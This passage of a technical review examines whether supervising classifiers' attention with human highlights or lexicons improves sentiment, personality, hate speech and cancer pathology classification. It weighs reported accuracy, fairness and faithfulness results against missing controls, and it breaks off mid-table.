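In an invented example, the review "tidy room but awful food" is labelled negative, and the lexicon marks "tidy" and "awful". Their polarity scores are 1 and −6, and the other words score 0. Once the attention weights reach the first targets, the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.91.

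| Word | First target | Probability of "negative" without the word's weight | Change | New mark | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tidy | 0.465 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| awful | 0.465 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.946 |
| each other word | 0.023 | not tested | | 0 | 0.002 |

"Tidy" loses nearly all of its target because the prediction hardly depends on it. Its mark is halved but the multiplier is doubled, so its score before the softmax is still 3, while the score of "awful" rises to 6. If every marked word in a text fails the test, the same cancellation leaves all the targets unchanged. This can happen when a review contains two strongly negative words, since either one is enough for the label.

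One weakness of the test is that it measures how much the prediction changes but not whether the change is an improvement. If "tidy" had a polarity of 5, removing its weight would raise the probability of "negative" from 0.61 to 0.99. The word would pass and keep its full mark, although it pushes the prediction toward the wrong label. Tang and colleagues' masking loop, described earlier, uses the label to tell whether a word helps or hurts the prediction.

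### Accuracy on film reviews and newsgroup posts

The classifier was a bidirectional GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with an attention layer. Its accuracies were:

| Attention target | Stanford reviews | IMDB | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.96 | 88.07 | 86.04 |
| The classifier's own attention | 83.53 | 86.93 | 85.12 |
| The classifier's own attention, revised by the test | 84.35 | 88.03 | 88.23 |
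| Marked vocabulary | 85.12 | 89.30 | 87.19 |
| Marked vocabulary, revised by the test | 85.72 | 90.10 | 89.13 |
| BERT, for comparison | 91.67 | 94.10 | 93.25 |

The vocabulary alone added about 1.2 points on each dataset, and the test added 0.6, 0.8 and 1.9 more. The gain was largest on the newsgroup posts, the smallest training set, but most of that gain came from the test rather than from people. The test alone beat the list of names when it started from the classifier's own attention.

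Choi and colleagues report one run per classifier. On IMDB, with 25,000 test reviews, 0.8 points is 200 reviews, which is more than the choice of test reviews would explain. On the Stanford reviews, 0.6 points is 11 sentences, and a different random start could easily produce that. They also report no control with a random word list of the same size, which would show whether the choice of words mattered. The closest comparison uses the classifier's own attention as the target. It lowered accuracy everywhere, so an attention penalty does not help by itself, but that target requires hardly any change in the weights.

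An annotator highlighted words in 500 IMDB reviews. The classifier trained on those reviews did better with the highlights than with the plain vocabulary, so the claim in the paper's title, *Less is More*, doesn't hold for the vocabulary without the test when the number of reviews is equal. But the vocabulary can be applied to any number of labelled reviews, and accuracy kept improving with 1,000 or more.

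The corrected weights also became more faithful by one measure, their distance from Shapley values, which estimate a word's contribution from predictions with and without it in many combinations of words. Choi and colleagues found that this distance on IMDB fell from 52.6 without supervision to 12.7 with the vocabulary and 8.9 with the test.

*ER-Test* (2022) supports the use of a lexicon, with three runs per setting. It trained a transformer on the Stanford reviews and supervised its last-layer attention with either highlights or sentiment lexicons. Accuracy on the Stanford reviews and on three kinds of review that the model had not trained on was:

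| Training | Stanford reviews | Amazon products | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| With highlights | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| With lexicons | 94.4 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 94.3 |

The lexicons produced most of the gain on unfamiliar reviews, and neither target made a significant difference on familiar ones. But few tasks have a ready-made lexicon as good as those for sentiment.

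### Three ways to give BERT the highlights

Chriqui and colleagues returned to highlights in individual texts and to the setting where they should matter most, with few training texts and one label much rarer than the other. They added up the highlights of three annotators, so that a word marked by all three counted three times as much as a word marked by one, and scaled the result to sum to 1. They tried three ways of combining this human attention with BERT's, which they averaged over the 12 heads of a layer:

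- Loss: a training penalty moves the CLS token's attention in the last layer toward the highlights.
- Normalizer: the human weights, times a constant, are an extra term in the last layer's attention weights when BERT computes the final CLS vector.
- Prior: the same penalty as in the loss method applies to the first layer.

The printed formula for the penalty adds the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights to the loss, which would penalize agreement. Agreement rose in the experiments, so the code presumably reverses the sign.

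One task was to label the Yelp reviews that Sen and colleagues had collected. Chriqui and colleagues drew training sets of 250 to 2,000 reviews and varied the share of the rarer label. The test set always had 200 reviews, split evenly between the labels. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive review above a random negative one. Each entry gives BERT's AUC without highlights, then with the loss method, averaged over 20 random draws.

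| Share of the rarer label | 250 reviews | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 → 0.84 | 0.75 → 0.94 | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.87 → 0.96 | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

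The gains from highlighted words shrink as the training set grows, and they disappear in balanced sets, where BERT already reaches an AUC of 0.98 with 250 reviews. In the hardest case, where BERT trained on only two or three reviews with the rarer label, highlights raised its AUC by 0.20.

Imbalance hurts BERT even when the number of rare examples barely changes. A set of 250 reviews with 10% in the rarer label, one of 500 with 5% and one of 2,000 with 1% all contain 20 to 25 reviews with that label. BERT alone reached 0.94, 0.93 and 0.83 on them, and highlights added 0.04, 0.03 and 0.11, which makes up for much of the damage. The comparison doesn't include simpler remedies for imbalance, such as counting errors on the rarer label more heavily.

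The other two methods improved the AUC less. The prior method raised it by at most 0.07 and once lowered it by 0.04. The normalizer method helped about as little on reviews and lowered the AUC in every setting of the personality task described next. The normalizer method used human weights only in training, so BERT probably learned to depend on a signal that the test texts lacked.

The loss method again mostly helped in the smallest and least balanced sets when GPT-2 or XLNet replaced BERT. But with 2,000 reviews at 1%, GPT-2's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.85.

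### Highlights from annotators who were often wrong

The second task was to tell from Facebook posts whether the writer was an introvert or an extrovert. At least three annotators with a qualification in psychology read each text, labelled it and highlighted the words that suggested the writer's type. Their majority vote matched the writer's own report in only 124 of 250 cases, about chance level. Chriqui and colleagues therefore trained separate classifiers on the annotators' labels and the writers' own reports, using only highlights from annotators who had chosen the same label as the one used for training.

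| Labels | Training texts | BERT | With highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, unbalanced | 105 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Majority vote, balanced | 160 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Writer's own report, unbalanced | 54 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Writer's own report, balanced | 107 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Here the clear gains came in the balanced sets, the reverse of the pattern for reviews. The strangest result is in the last row, where highlights from annotators who could not identify introverts better than chance raised the AUC for identifying them by 0.11. The annotators may still have highlighted relevant words, such as those about parties or friends, or the penalty may help for a reason unrelated to which words they chose.

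### Would random highlights have worked as well?

The 20 random draws make it unlikely that the large gains on unbalanced reviews are luck. But Chriqui and colleagues trained no classifier on random highlights, so their results don't show that the highlights caused the gains. Zaidan and colleagues averaged over nine overlapping training sets and tested significance, but they didn't try random highlights either. Deleting the highlighted phrases from the training reviews did hurt an ordinary classifier, so the phrases contain real evidence, but random phrases might also have improved training.

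*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) shows why the control matters. It examined two methods that train a network to answer questions about images by looking where people look. On a test with a different mix of answers from the training set, one method raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, but using random image regions as the target raised it to 48.1%. Accuracy on the training set fell by 10 points or more, and Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalty helped by keeping the network from memorizing which answers were common. A BERT classifier trained on 99% positive reviews has a similar bias to correct.

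*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) trained a language model to output a rationale along with its label for pairs of sentences. Training with shuffled rationales gave less robust models than training with real ones on all but one test set. The method doesn't act on attention directly, so this result is only weak evidence about attention penalties.

Chriqui and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the simpler explanation. BERT concentrated its attention on a few words, and the loss method spread it more evenly. On the personality texts, the cosine similarity between attention and the highlights rose from 0.19–0.27 to 0.45–0.48. Perfectly even attention would score about 0.36 if the highlights marked 13% of the words, the share reported for these texts, and weighted them equally. A good part of the increase could therefore come from spreading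 attention out, as it did with McGuire and Tomuro's random reading times.

Supervising the last layer may also change the attention weights without changing which words the model uses. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a transformer on the Stanford reviews 15 times with such a penalty. The attention's agreement with human rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6, on a scale where 50 is chance. But when they measured agreement by tracking each word's contribution through all the layers, it was 58.5 before and 58.4 after. Forcing attention to match the rationales across the whole network raised that second figure to 76.9, but lowered the F1 score on the Stanford test from 94.4 to 91.1.

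The last-layer penalty raised the average F1 on unfamiliar film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer runs turned out badly. In the review results, the standard deviation across draws also fell, from 0.10 to 0.03 with 500 reviews at 1%. Highlights may therefore work more by preventing BERT's worst training runs than by teaching it the right words.

The benefit is also inconsistent. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) supervised the last-layer attention of four small transformers on 14 versions of six tasks, with three runs each. The average score rose in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version.

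### What highlights cost

Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators with and without highlighting. With highlighting, three took 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 times as long, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. The extra time is modest for most people because they must find the evidence anyway to choose a label.

If highlighting doubles the time spent on each review, highlighting and labeling 800 reviews takes as long as labeling 1,600. Zaidan and colleagues' classifier reached 89.3% accuracy with the 800 highlighted reviews and 88.5% with the 1,600 labeled ones, a difference of fewer than two test reviews. Highlighting only half of the 800 reviews gave 89.2% in three quarters of the time. Highlights are therefore worth collecting when texts are scarce, but when texts are plentiful, labeling more of them works about as well. The same choice arises with cancer pathology reports, covered below.

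Chriqui and colleagues calculate that highlights save an average of 484 labelled reviews when the rarer label makes up 5% of the set, but that figure leaves out the time spent highlighting. If three annotators each take twice as long per review when highlighting, 250 highlighted reviews take as much time as 1,500 single labels, while BERT alone would need about 734. With one annotator, they take as much time as 500 labels, and the paper reports consistent gains from one annotator's highlights. Highlighting therefore saves time only if one annotator's highlights are enough.

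### Switching off features instead of moving attention

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) let people correct the network itself. Their classifiers had no attention layer. Each had 30 features that respond to phrases of two to four words, and an output layer that counts each feature toward one label or another. For every feature, the researchers drew a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the label it suggested, or neither. If the majority disagreed with the output layer, the researchers switched the feature off before retraining only the output layer on the original data.

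The main test was to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 863 training texts. Many features had learned the names of people who posted in the atheism group, such as "Keith" and "Gregg". Switching off about 14 of the 30 features, based on the workers' answers, lowered the F1 score on posts from the same newsgroups from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it on web pages about the same two subjects from 0.731 to 0.799. Like "Tuesday" in the restaurant reviews, the names were useless outside the training data, except on test posts from the same newsgroups.

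These are averages of three runs. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not switch off 14 random features for comparison, so part of the gain could come from having a smaller network. An earlier experiment partly eases this concern. Workers rated the features of a network that was trained on 500 Yelp reviews and had an F1 score of 0.732. The score fell to 0.676 without the ten best-rated features and rose to 0.743 without the ten worst-rated ones. The rise is within the variation between runs, but the workers could clearly tell useful features from useless ones.

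They were less reliable at removing bias. Their choices reduced the difference in errors between men and women in a network that labelled short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. But in a network that detected abusive tweets, false alarms became more uneven between the sexes, partly because many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women.

Once a feature is off, the classifier cannot use it, whereas a classifier with an encoder can move its attention to the highlighted words and still use the others. The effort of choosing which features to switch off also does not depend on the number of training texts. Ten workers judging each of thirty word clouds give 300 answers, but BERT has 768 features before its output layer, which would take 7,680 answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off attention heads instead, of which BERT has 144.

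## Hate speech detectors trained on annotators' highlights

Hate speech detectors tend to rely on words that name a group of people, so they flag harmless posts that mention the group and miss abusive posts that do not. Several teams have tried to correct this by training detectors on the words annotators highlighted. When one team trained a detector's attention this way, the attention matched the annotators' highlights far more closely, but the detector's labels and fairness scores hardly changed.

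### The HateXplain posts

Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. They found the posts by searching for words from lists of abusive terms, so many normal posts contain such words too. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority label counted. Mathew and colleagues excluded the 919 posts that got three different labels, leaving 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. Chance-corrected agreement on the labels was 0.46.

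The workers also named the group a post was about and, in hateful and offensive posts, highlighted the words that justified the label. Many of the highlights are slurs and insults. The three most common content words in the hate speech highlights occur in 30% of hateful posts. For offensive posts, the top three occur in 47%, and one of them is "white". A detector could therefore match the annotators on many posts by recognizing a few words.

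A slur can be an attack in one post and a greeting between friends in another, so a platform whose detector treats the word itself as abuse may silence the people it is trying to protect. Current moderation systems still have this problem. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audits five commercial moderation services and finds that they rely heavily on group identity terms. They flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argue against hate, and plain descriptions that mention Black people, Jews, gay people or Muslims. They also missed coded hate speech that names no group. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tests eight systems based on large language models, and one older service, on posts with three reclaimed slurs. No system agreed reliably with annotators from the communities concerned, and all of them did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed.

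To measure this bias, Mathew and colleagues use three AUC scores for each of ten target groups. Each is the probability that the detector rates a random toxic post (hateful or offensive) as more toxic than a random normal one. They differ in which posts mention the group:

- Within-group AUC: both posts mention it.
- False-alarm AUC: only the normal post mentions it. A low score means that harmless mentions look abusive to the detector.
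- Missed-abuse AUC: only the toxic post mentions it. A low score means that abuse of the group looks harmless.

They then combine the ten groups' scores with a mean that gives more weight to low scores. If nine groups score 0.85 and one scores 0.60, the result is 0.79, compared with a plain average of 0.83.

### Training on the highlights in two stages

Mathew and colleagues were the first to try training on the highlights. They averaged the annotators' marks for each post, converted the averages to target weights with a softmax, and penalized BERT when the CLS token's attention in the last layer differed from those targets. Posts labeled normal have no highlights, so their target weights were all equal.

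Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, point out a flaw in these attention targets. When a hateful post contains no slur, annotators often highlight nearly all of it, so its target is spread evenly across the words, almost the same as for a normal post.

Their alternative, masked rationale prediction, has two stages. In the first, BERT reads a post together with half of its marks and predicts the other half. For the invented post "people like that ruin this town", it might be told that annotators marked "ruin" and have to predict whether they marked "town". The network adds a vector for each known mark to the word's own vector, and uses a vector of zeros for each hidden mark. In the second stage, BERT starts from the parameters it learned in the first and trains on the labels as usual, without any marks. Neither stage uses a penalty on attention.

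### Supervising one attention head

Eilertsen and colleagues act on attention more directly. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention, takes the CLS token's attention in a single head of BERT (layer 8, head 7) and compares it with the highlights:

total loss = classification loss + μ × (1/L) Σ_j (α_j − r_j)²

Here L is the number of tokens, α_j is the head's attention weight on token j, and r_j is 1 if at least half of the annotators who highlighted the post marked that token, and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only to offensive and hateful posts that have highlights. Attention on normal posts is unconstrained, which avoids the clash that Kim and colleagues describe.

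The penalty's effect is easiest to see in a 20-token post with five tokens marked and μ set to 10, the value Eilertsen and colleagues chose.

| Where the head puts its weight | Average squared distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All on the separator token | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Evenly on all 20 tokens | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| All on one marked token | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Evenly on the five marked tokens | 0.16 | 1.6 |

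Shifting one head's attention from the separator token to the words annotators marked lowers the loss by 1.4, as much as raising the probability of the correct label from 0.25 to 1. BERT has 143 other heads, so it can lower the loss this way without changing how it predicts the label.

### Labels and fairness

All the detectors in the next table are BERT models trained on the HateXplain posts. Mathew and colleagues trained the model in the first row, and Eilertsen and colleagues trained their own version, in the fifth row, to compare with their method. The third row is a control by Kim and colleagues, in which the first stage hides words instead of marks and BERT has to guess the hidden words.

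| Detector | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Within-group AUC | False-alarm AUC | Missed-abuse AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, original version | 0.690 | 0.674 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| Last-layer attention supervised | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| Two stages, words hidden | 0.700 | 0.675 | 0.790 | 0.677 | 0.809 |
| Two stages, marks hidden | 0.704 | 0.699 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
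| Labels only, newer version | 0.684 | 0.671 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.817 |
| One head supervised | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

The test set has about 1,920 posts, so one point of accuracy is about 19 posts, or roughly the standard error of a single score. The supervised-head detector's macro-F1 also varied by one point across five random starts. Only masked rationale prediction improves macro-F1 by clearly more than this, scoring 2.5 points above the original BERT. Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they compared different shares of hidden marks on the test set, which slightly favors the share they chose.

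The control trained BERT to guess hidden words, whereas masked rationale prediction trains it to guess hidden highlight marks. The control raised one fairness measure, the missed-abuse AUC, from 0.757 to 0.809, about half the gain from masked rationale prediction. But it lowered another, the false-alarm AUC, from 0.709 to 0.677, while masked rationale prediction raised it to 0.748. This difference is the best evidence in the table that training on highlights teaches a detector not to treat every mention of a group as abuse. Masked rationale prediction achieves this without training attention directly.

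Eilertsen and colleagues present their missed-abuse AUC of 0.835 as the second best of all the methods. But their BERT without a supervised head already reached 0.817, and a second table in the paper gives 0.819 for the supervised head. The two versions of BERT trained only on labels differ by 0.045 in within-group AUC and 0.060 in missed-abuse AUC. Supervising the head changed none of the three fairness scores by more than 0.018, so most of the differences from earlier methods come from how each team trained and tested BERT.

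### Attention that improved while the labels did not

The next table measures the attention weights, using the same measures as before.

| Detector | Token F1 | IoU F1 | Area under precision-recall curve | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, original version | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Last-layer attention supervised | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
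| Two stages, marks hidden | 0.504 | 0.141 | 0.745 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| One head supervised | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Mathew and colleagues' penalty made BERT's attention match the annotators' highlights less closely, but in an LSTM network the same penalty improved the match, raising token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506. They chose the penalty's strength based on how well the classifier labelled posts, not on this match. Masked rationale prediction hardly changed BERT's attention, even though it included a training stage in which BERT predicted the highlights.

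Supervising one head raised its agreement with the annotators' highlights. Eilertsen and colleagues claim 2.4 times better explainability, which is the ratio of their IoU F1 to that of the best earlier detector, the LSTM network with supervised attention. IoU F1 and token F1 depend on the rule for which words count as highlighted. The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on the order of the weights, and on it the supervised head (0.753) did no better than the attention of ordinary BERT (0.778). The head's precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.58, so nearly every word it highlighted was one the annotators had marked, but it missed about two in five of the marked words.

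Eilertsen and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty:

| μ | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Correlation of attention with the marks | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.684 | 0.671 | −0.08 | 0.122 |
| 0.05 | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.48 | 0.540 |
| 1 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.59 | 0.619 |
| 10 | 0.695 | 0.683 | 0.62 | 0.648 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.65 | 0.678 |

With a μ of 0.05, the head had already made most of its gain in agreement with the annotators' highlights, but the detector labelled posts no better than before. Macro-F1 was 2.3 points higher at a μ of 100, but between these two values it rose and fell irregularly, by about as much as it varied between random starts. The pattern was similar on HateBRXplain, a collection of 7,000 Portuguese comments from Instagram, where a μ of 10 raised the head's token F1 from 0 to 0.75 and macro-F1 from 0.903 to 0.906.

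One post in the test set compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop, and the annotators labeled it hate speech. Without supervision, the attention head spread its weight over neutral words, and BERT assigned a probability of 7% to hate speech and 90% to offensive. With supervision, the head focused on the metaphor and the probability of hate speech rose to 39%, but offensive was still at 60%, so BERT still chose the wrong label.

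Some of the supervised detector's apparent errors may be annotators' mistakes. The detector disagreed with the official label on 597 test posts, and two researchers judged 335 of those labels doubtful. Removing those 335 posts raised macro-F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. But the researchers reviewed only posts where the detector disagreed with the label, and removing such posts always raises the score. There may be as many doubtful labels among the posts where the detector and the annotators agreed.

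### Keeping the annotators' disagreement

Both methods reduce the annotators' answers to one label and one set of words. Muscato and colleagues reimplemented them to see what changes when the training data keeps the disagreement. A hard label is the majority's choice, and a soft label records the split, such as 0.67 hate speech and 0.33 offensive. A hard rationale keeps the words a majority marked, while a soft rationale gives every word a value based on how many annotators marked it. Muscato and colleagues also tried a union rationale, which keeps every word that at least one annotator marked.

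Suppose three annotators read "people like that ruin this town". One marks "ruin", another marks "people like that ruin", and the third marks "ruin this town".

| Word | Annotators who marked it | Hard | Union | Soft | Soft, scaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruin | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| each other word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.125 |

The hard rationale drops the words around "ruin", and the union of the highlights gives "this" as much importance as "ruin". The soft rationale preserves how the words rank in importance and how uncertain the annotators were.

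The table gives the results for the supervised head. The last column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the detector's label probabilities and the distribution of the annotators' labels, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Data | Targets | Accuracy | Token F1 | Area under precision-recall curve | Comprehensiveness | Distance from annotators' split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | hard | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | 0.180 |
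| English | hard labels, union rationales | 0.674 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 | 0.124 |
| English | soft | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 | 0.120 |
| Portuguese | hard | 0.904 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.454 | 0.061 |
| Portuguese | hard labels, union rationales | 0.897 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.259 | 0.063 |
| Portuguese | soft | 0.909 | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.388 | 0.048 |

Soft targets made the detector's probabilities follow the annotators' split more closely in both languages, and accuracy changed by about a point at most. The attention also agreed a little better with the annotators in English, but less in Portuguese. The Portuguese annotators agreed with each other more often, so there was less disagreement for hard rationales to discard. For masked rationale prediction, soft targets increased the distance from the split, from 0.125 to 0.139 in English and from 0.056 to 0.064 in Portuguese. Muscato and colleagues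 conclude that softer targets generally do better, but these figures support that mainly for the supervised head.

Each new result comes from one fixed random seed. The standard English scores in the hard rows match those in the original papers to the third decimal, which would be unlikely if the models had been retrained. If the scores were copied from those papers, the table compares five-run averages with single runs. The loss function also mattered more than the targets. With the same soft targets in English, token F1 was 0.681 with one loss and 0.474 with another, and hard targets scored between the two.

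Muscato and colleagues included a version with randomly sampled words as targets. In English its IoU F1 was 0.557, the highest of any version. An attention head cannot learn to agree with annotators from words drawn at random from the whole post, so the sample was probably drawn from words that some annotator had marked. If so, this version is not the random-word control that much of this research lacks.

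Another of their measures, soft accuracy, multiplies the share of annotators who chose each label by the probability the detector gives that label, then adds up the products. If the annotators split 0.67 to 0.33, a detector that reproduces this split scores 0.56, while one that gives the majority label a probability of 1 scores 0.67. The formula as printed therefore rewards ignoring the minority, so the distance in the table is the better measure.

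Their example of a detector with soft targets also supports the method less than they suggest. Two annotators called a post about immigration hate speech and one called it offensive. The detector highlighted more of the words that any of them had marked, but it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hate speech" 0.3, nearly the reverse of the annotators' split.

Five people rated the highlights for 40 English posts. Among other things, they judged whether the highlighted words had influenced the prediction, which Jacovi and Goldberg say people cannot do. The raters often disagreed.

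### Blending predicted highlights into the weights

In Supervised Rational Attention, the highlights shape one head among 144. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, give them a larger role. Their classifier, CHARM, identifies which moral concerns a text appeals to: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, each in a positive and a negative form. It uses Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, as its encoder. A small added layer, trained on highlights in 3,245 tweets in four languages, predicts which words an annotator would mark. CHARM then blends this prediction with the ordinary attention weights:

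α_j = (1 − b) × (ordinary weight of word j) + b × (predicted highlight share of word j)

Training sets the factor b, a number between 0 and 1 that blends each word's ordinary attention weight with its highlight share. If b is 0.5, a word with an ordinary weight of 0.05 and a highlight share of 0.35 gets a blended weight of 0.20. The classifier multiplies each word vector by its blended weight and adds up the results. It also receives seven scores from a dictionary of words about cooperation, and it predicts hate speech as a second task.

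Fu and Rizoiu removed one part at a time. The table compares the full classifier with a version that has no training on highlights.

| Test data | F1 without highlights | F1 with highlights | AUC without | AUC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in four languages, ten labels | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Twitter posts | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reddit comments | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
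| News articles | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Debate arguments | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Everyday social norms | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Rules of thumb for chatbots | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Short moral scenarios | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

F1 rose by as much as 0.07, but AUC never rose by more than 0.01. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the cut-off for each label, which Fu and Rizoiu tuned on separate validation data. Highlights may therefore have made the cut-offs work better on new data without improving how the model ranks examples. The largest F1 gain was on only 132 scenarios, where F1 had a standard deviation of 0.05 across cross-validation folds.

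The weights changed much more. On the tweets in four languages, token F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.63 and IoU F1 from 0.14 to 0.62. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.04 to 0.25 and sufficiency improved from 0.20 to 0.02, so the highlighted words also mattered more to the prediction.

### Better reasoning or trained imitation

Mathew and colleagues hoped that training on highlights would make a detector decide more as people do, and Eilertsen and colleagues took the closer match between attention and highlights as a sign that a network can include human reasoning. But the supervised attention head might instead have learned to copy the annotators' highlights while the rest of BERT labels posts as it did before.

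The head's faithfulness scores give little support to the first reading. Its comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly below the 0.447 for ordinary BERT's attention, though its sufficiency was better. Eilertsen and colleagues give no faithfulness scores for the same head without supervision, so the penalty's effect on faithfulness is unknown.

Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for the same kind of penalty in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*. They trained BERTimbau, a Portuguese BERT, on HateBRXplain's comments and used the words that annotators had marked as expressing a moral judgment as targets.

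| Task | Training | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech or not | labels only | 0.903 | 0.846 | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Hate speech or not | with moral highlights | 0.911 | 0.896 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| Type of moral concern | labels only | 0.720 | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.055 |
| Type of moral concern | with moral highlights | 0.723 | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.056 |

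Agreement with the annotators rose on both tasks. On hate speech, comprehensiveness got slightly worse, while sufficiency, for which lower is better, improved slightly. On moral concerns, comprehensiveness improved and sufficiency hardly changed. The detector classified six more of the 700 hate speech comments correctly. The same study also shows that agreement is a poor guide to a detector's ability. A multilingual BERT trained on the same comments without highlights had an accuracy of 0.534 on hate speech, barely better than guessing. Yet its agreement with the annotators, measured by token F1, was 0.883, higher than that of the Portuguese BERT that got 90% right.

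Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also cannot show whether a single supervised head influences the prediction or only imitates the annotators' highlights, because they delete words from the post and leave the head unchanged. Annotators mark slurs, and a detector reacts to slurs through many of its heads, so deleting the words that the supervised head highlights would change the prediction even if that head had no influence on it. A direct test would change the head's weights, as Serrano and Smith did with other classifiers, and check whether the label changes. Neither Eilertsen and colleagues nor Muscato and colleagues report this test.

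Two other findings suggest that supervised heads imitate the annotators' highlights. Eilertsen and colleagues supervised each of the 12 heads in layer 8 in turn, and token F1 was always between 0.648 and 0.657. Different heads in ordinary BERT do different work, so the penalty seems able to overwrite whatever a head was doing without making the labels less accurate. In the second finding, the supervised head put 99% of its weight on a reclaimed slur in a friendly post, and the detector correctly labelled the post as not offensive. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that supervision may therefore help a detector tell in-group use from abuse. But a slur alone cannot make a post harmless, so the evidence for the label must have come from the surrounding words, through other heads or earlier layers. A moderator who looked at the heat map would see the slur as the reason for the label "normal".

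The sentiment classifiers of Ferreira and colleagues showed the same gap between the words they attended to and the words they relied on. How much a classifier relied on the annotators' words also did not predict how well it did on unfamiliar texts. This counts against the hope that training a detector on highlights will make it fairer on posts unlike those it has seen.

CHARM's results differ because its classifier receives the text through the blended weights, so changing the weights must change its input. This makes its highlights a better explanation to show a moderator than those of a single supervised head. But deleting the highlighted words lowered the probability of the correct label by only 0.25 on average, and each remaining word's vector still contains information from the words around it.

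## Cancer pathology classifiers given human rationales or more reports

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, added phrases highlighted by specialists to the training texts of a cancer pathology report classifier, whereas the hate speech studies mostly used highlights to change attention weights. They then trained the same classifier with an equal number of additional reports instead. The reports raised accuracy more than the phrases did, and the classifier's attention to single words matched the specialists' highlights about equally well either way.

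### The reports and the highlights

A pathology report describes tissue taken from a patient. Cancer registries use it to record the primary site, the organ where the cancer began, which may not be the organ the tissue came from. The classifier chooses among 69 primary sites.

Metzner and colleagues used 128,649 reports from the registries of New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah, with 99,125 rationales. They trained on 87,252 reports, each with at least one rationale, and tested on 22,012, of which 2,446 had a rationale. The training reports average 594 words and their rationales 14 words, or about 4% of the text. A third of the rationales have five words or fewer.

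The rationales came from routine quality control. Software proposed a primary site for each report, and specialists checked about a tenth of the reports it had coded with enough confidence. When they disagreed with the software, they entered the correct site and highlighted the words that supported it. The training reports are therefore mostly ones that earlier software got wrong. Also, 83% of them come from New Jersey, compared with 49% of the test reports.

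### Highlights as extra training texts

Metzner and colleagues used Clinical Longformer, a transformer that was pretrained on medical text and can process 4,096 tokens at once. They used it in its plain form and with an added attention layer that gives weights to single words and to phrases. They made each rationale a separate training text with the same label as its report, and gave the classifier no rationales during testing.

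| Training texts | Plain: accuracy | Plain: macro-F1 | Phrase attention: accuracy | Phrase attention: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
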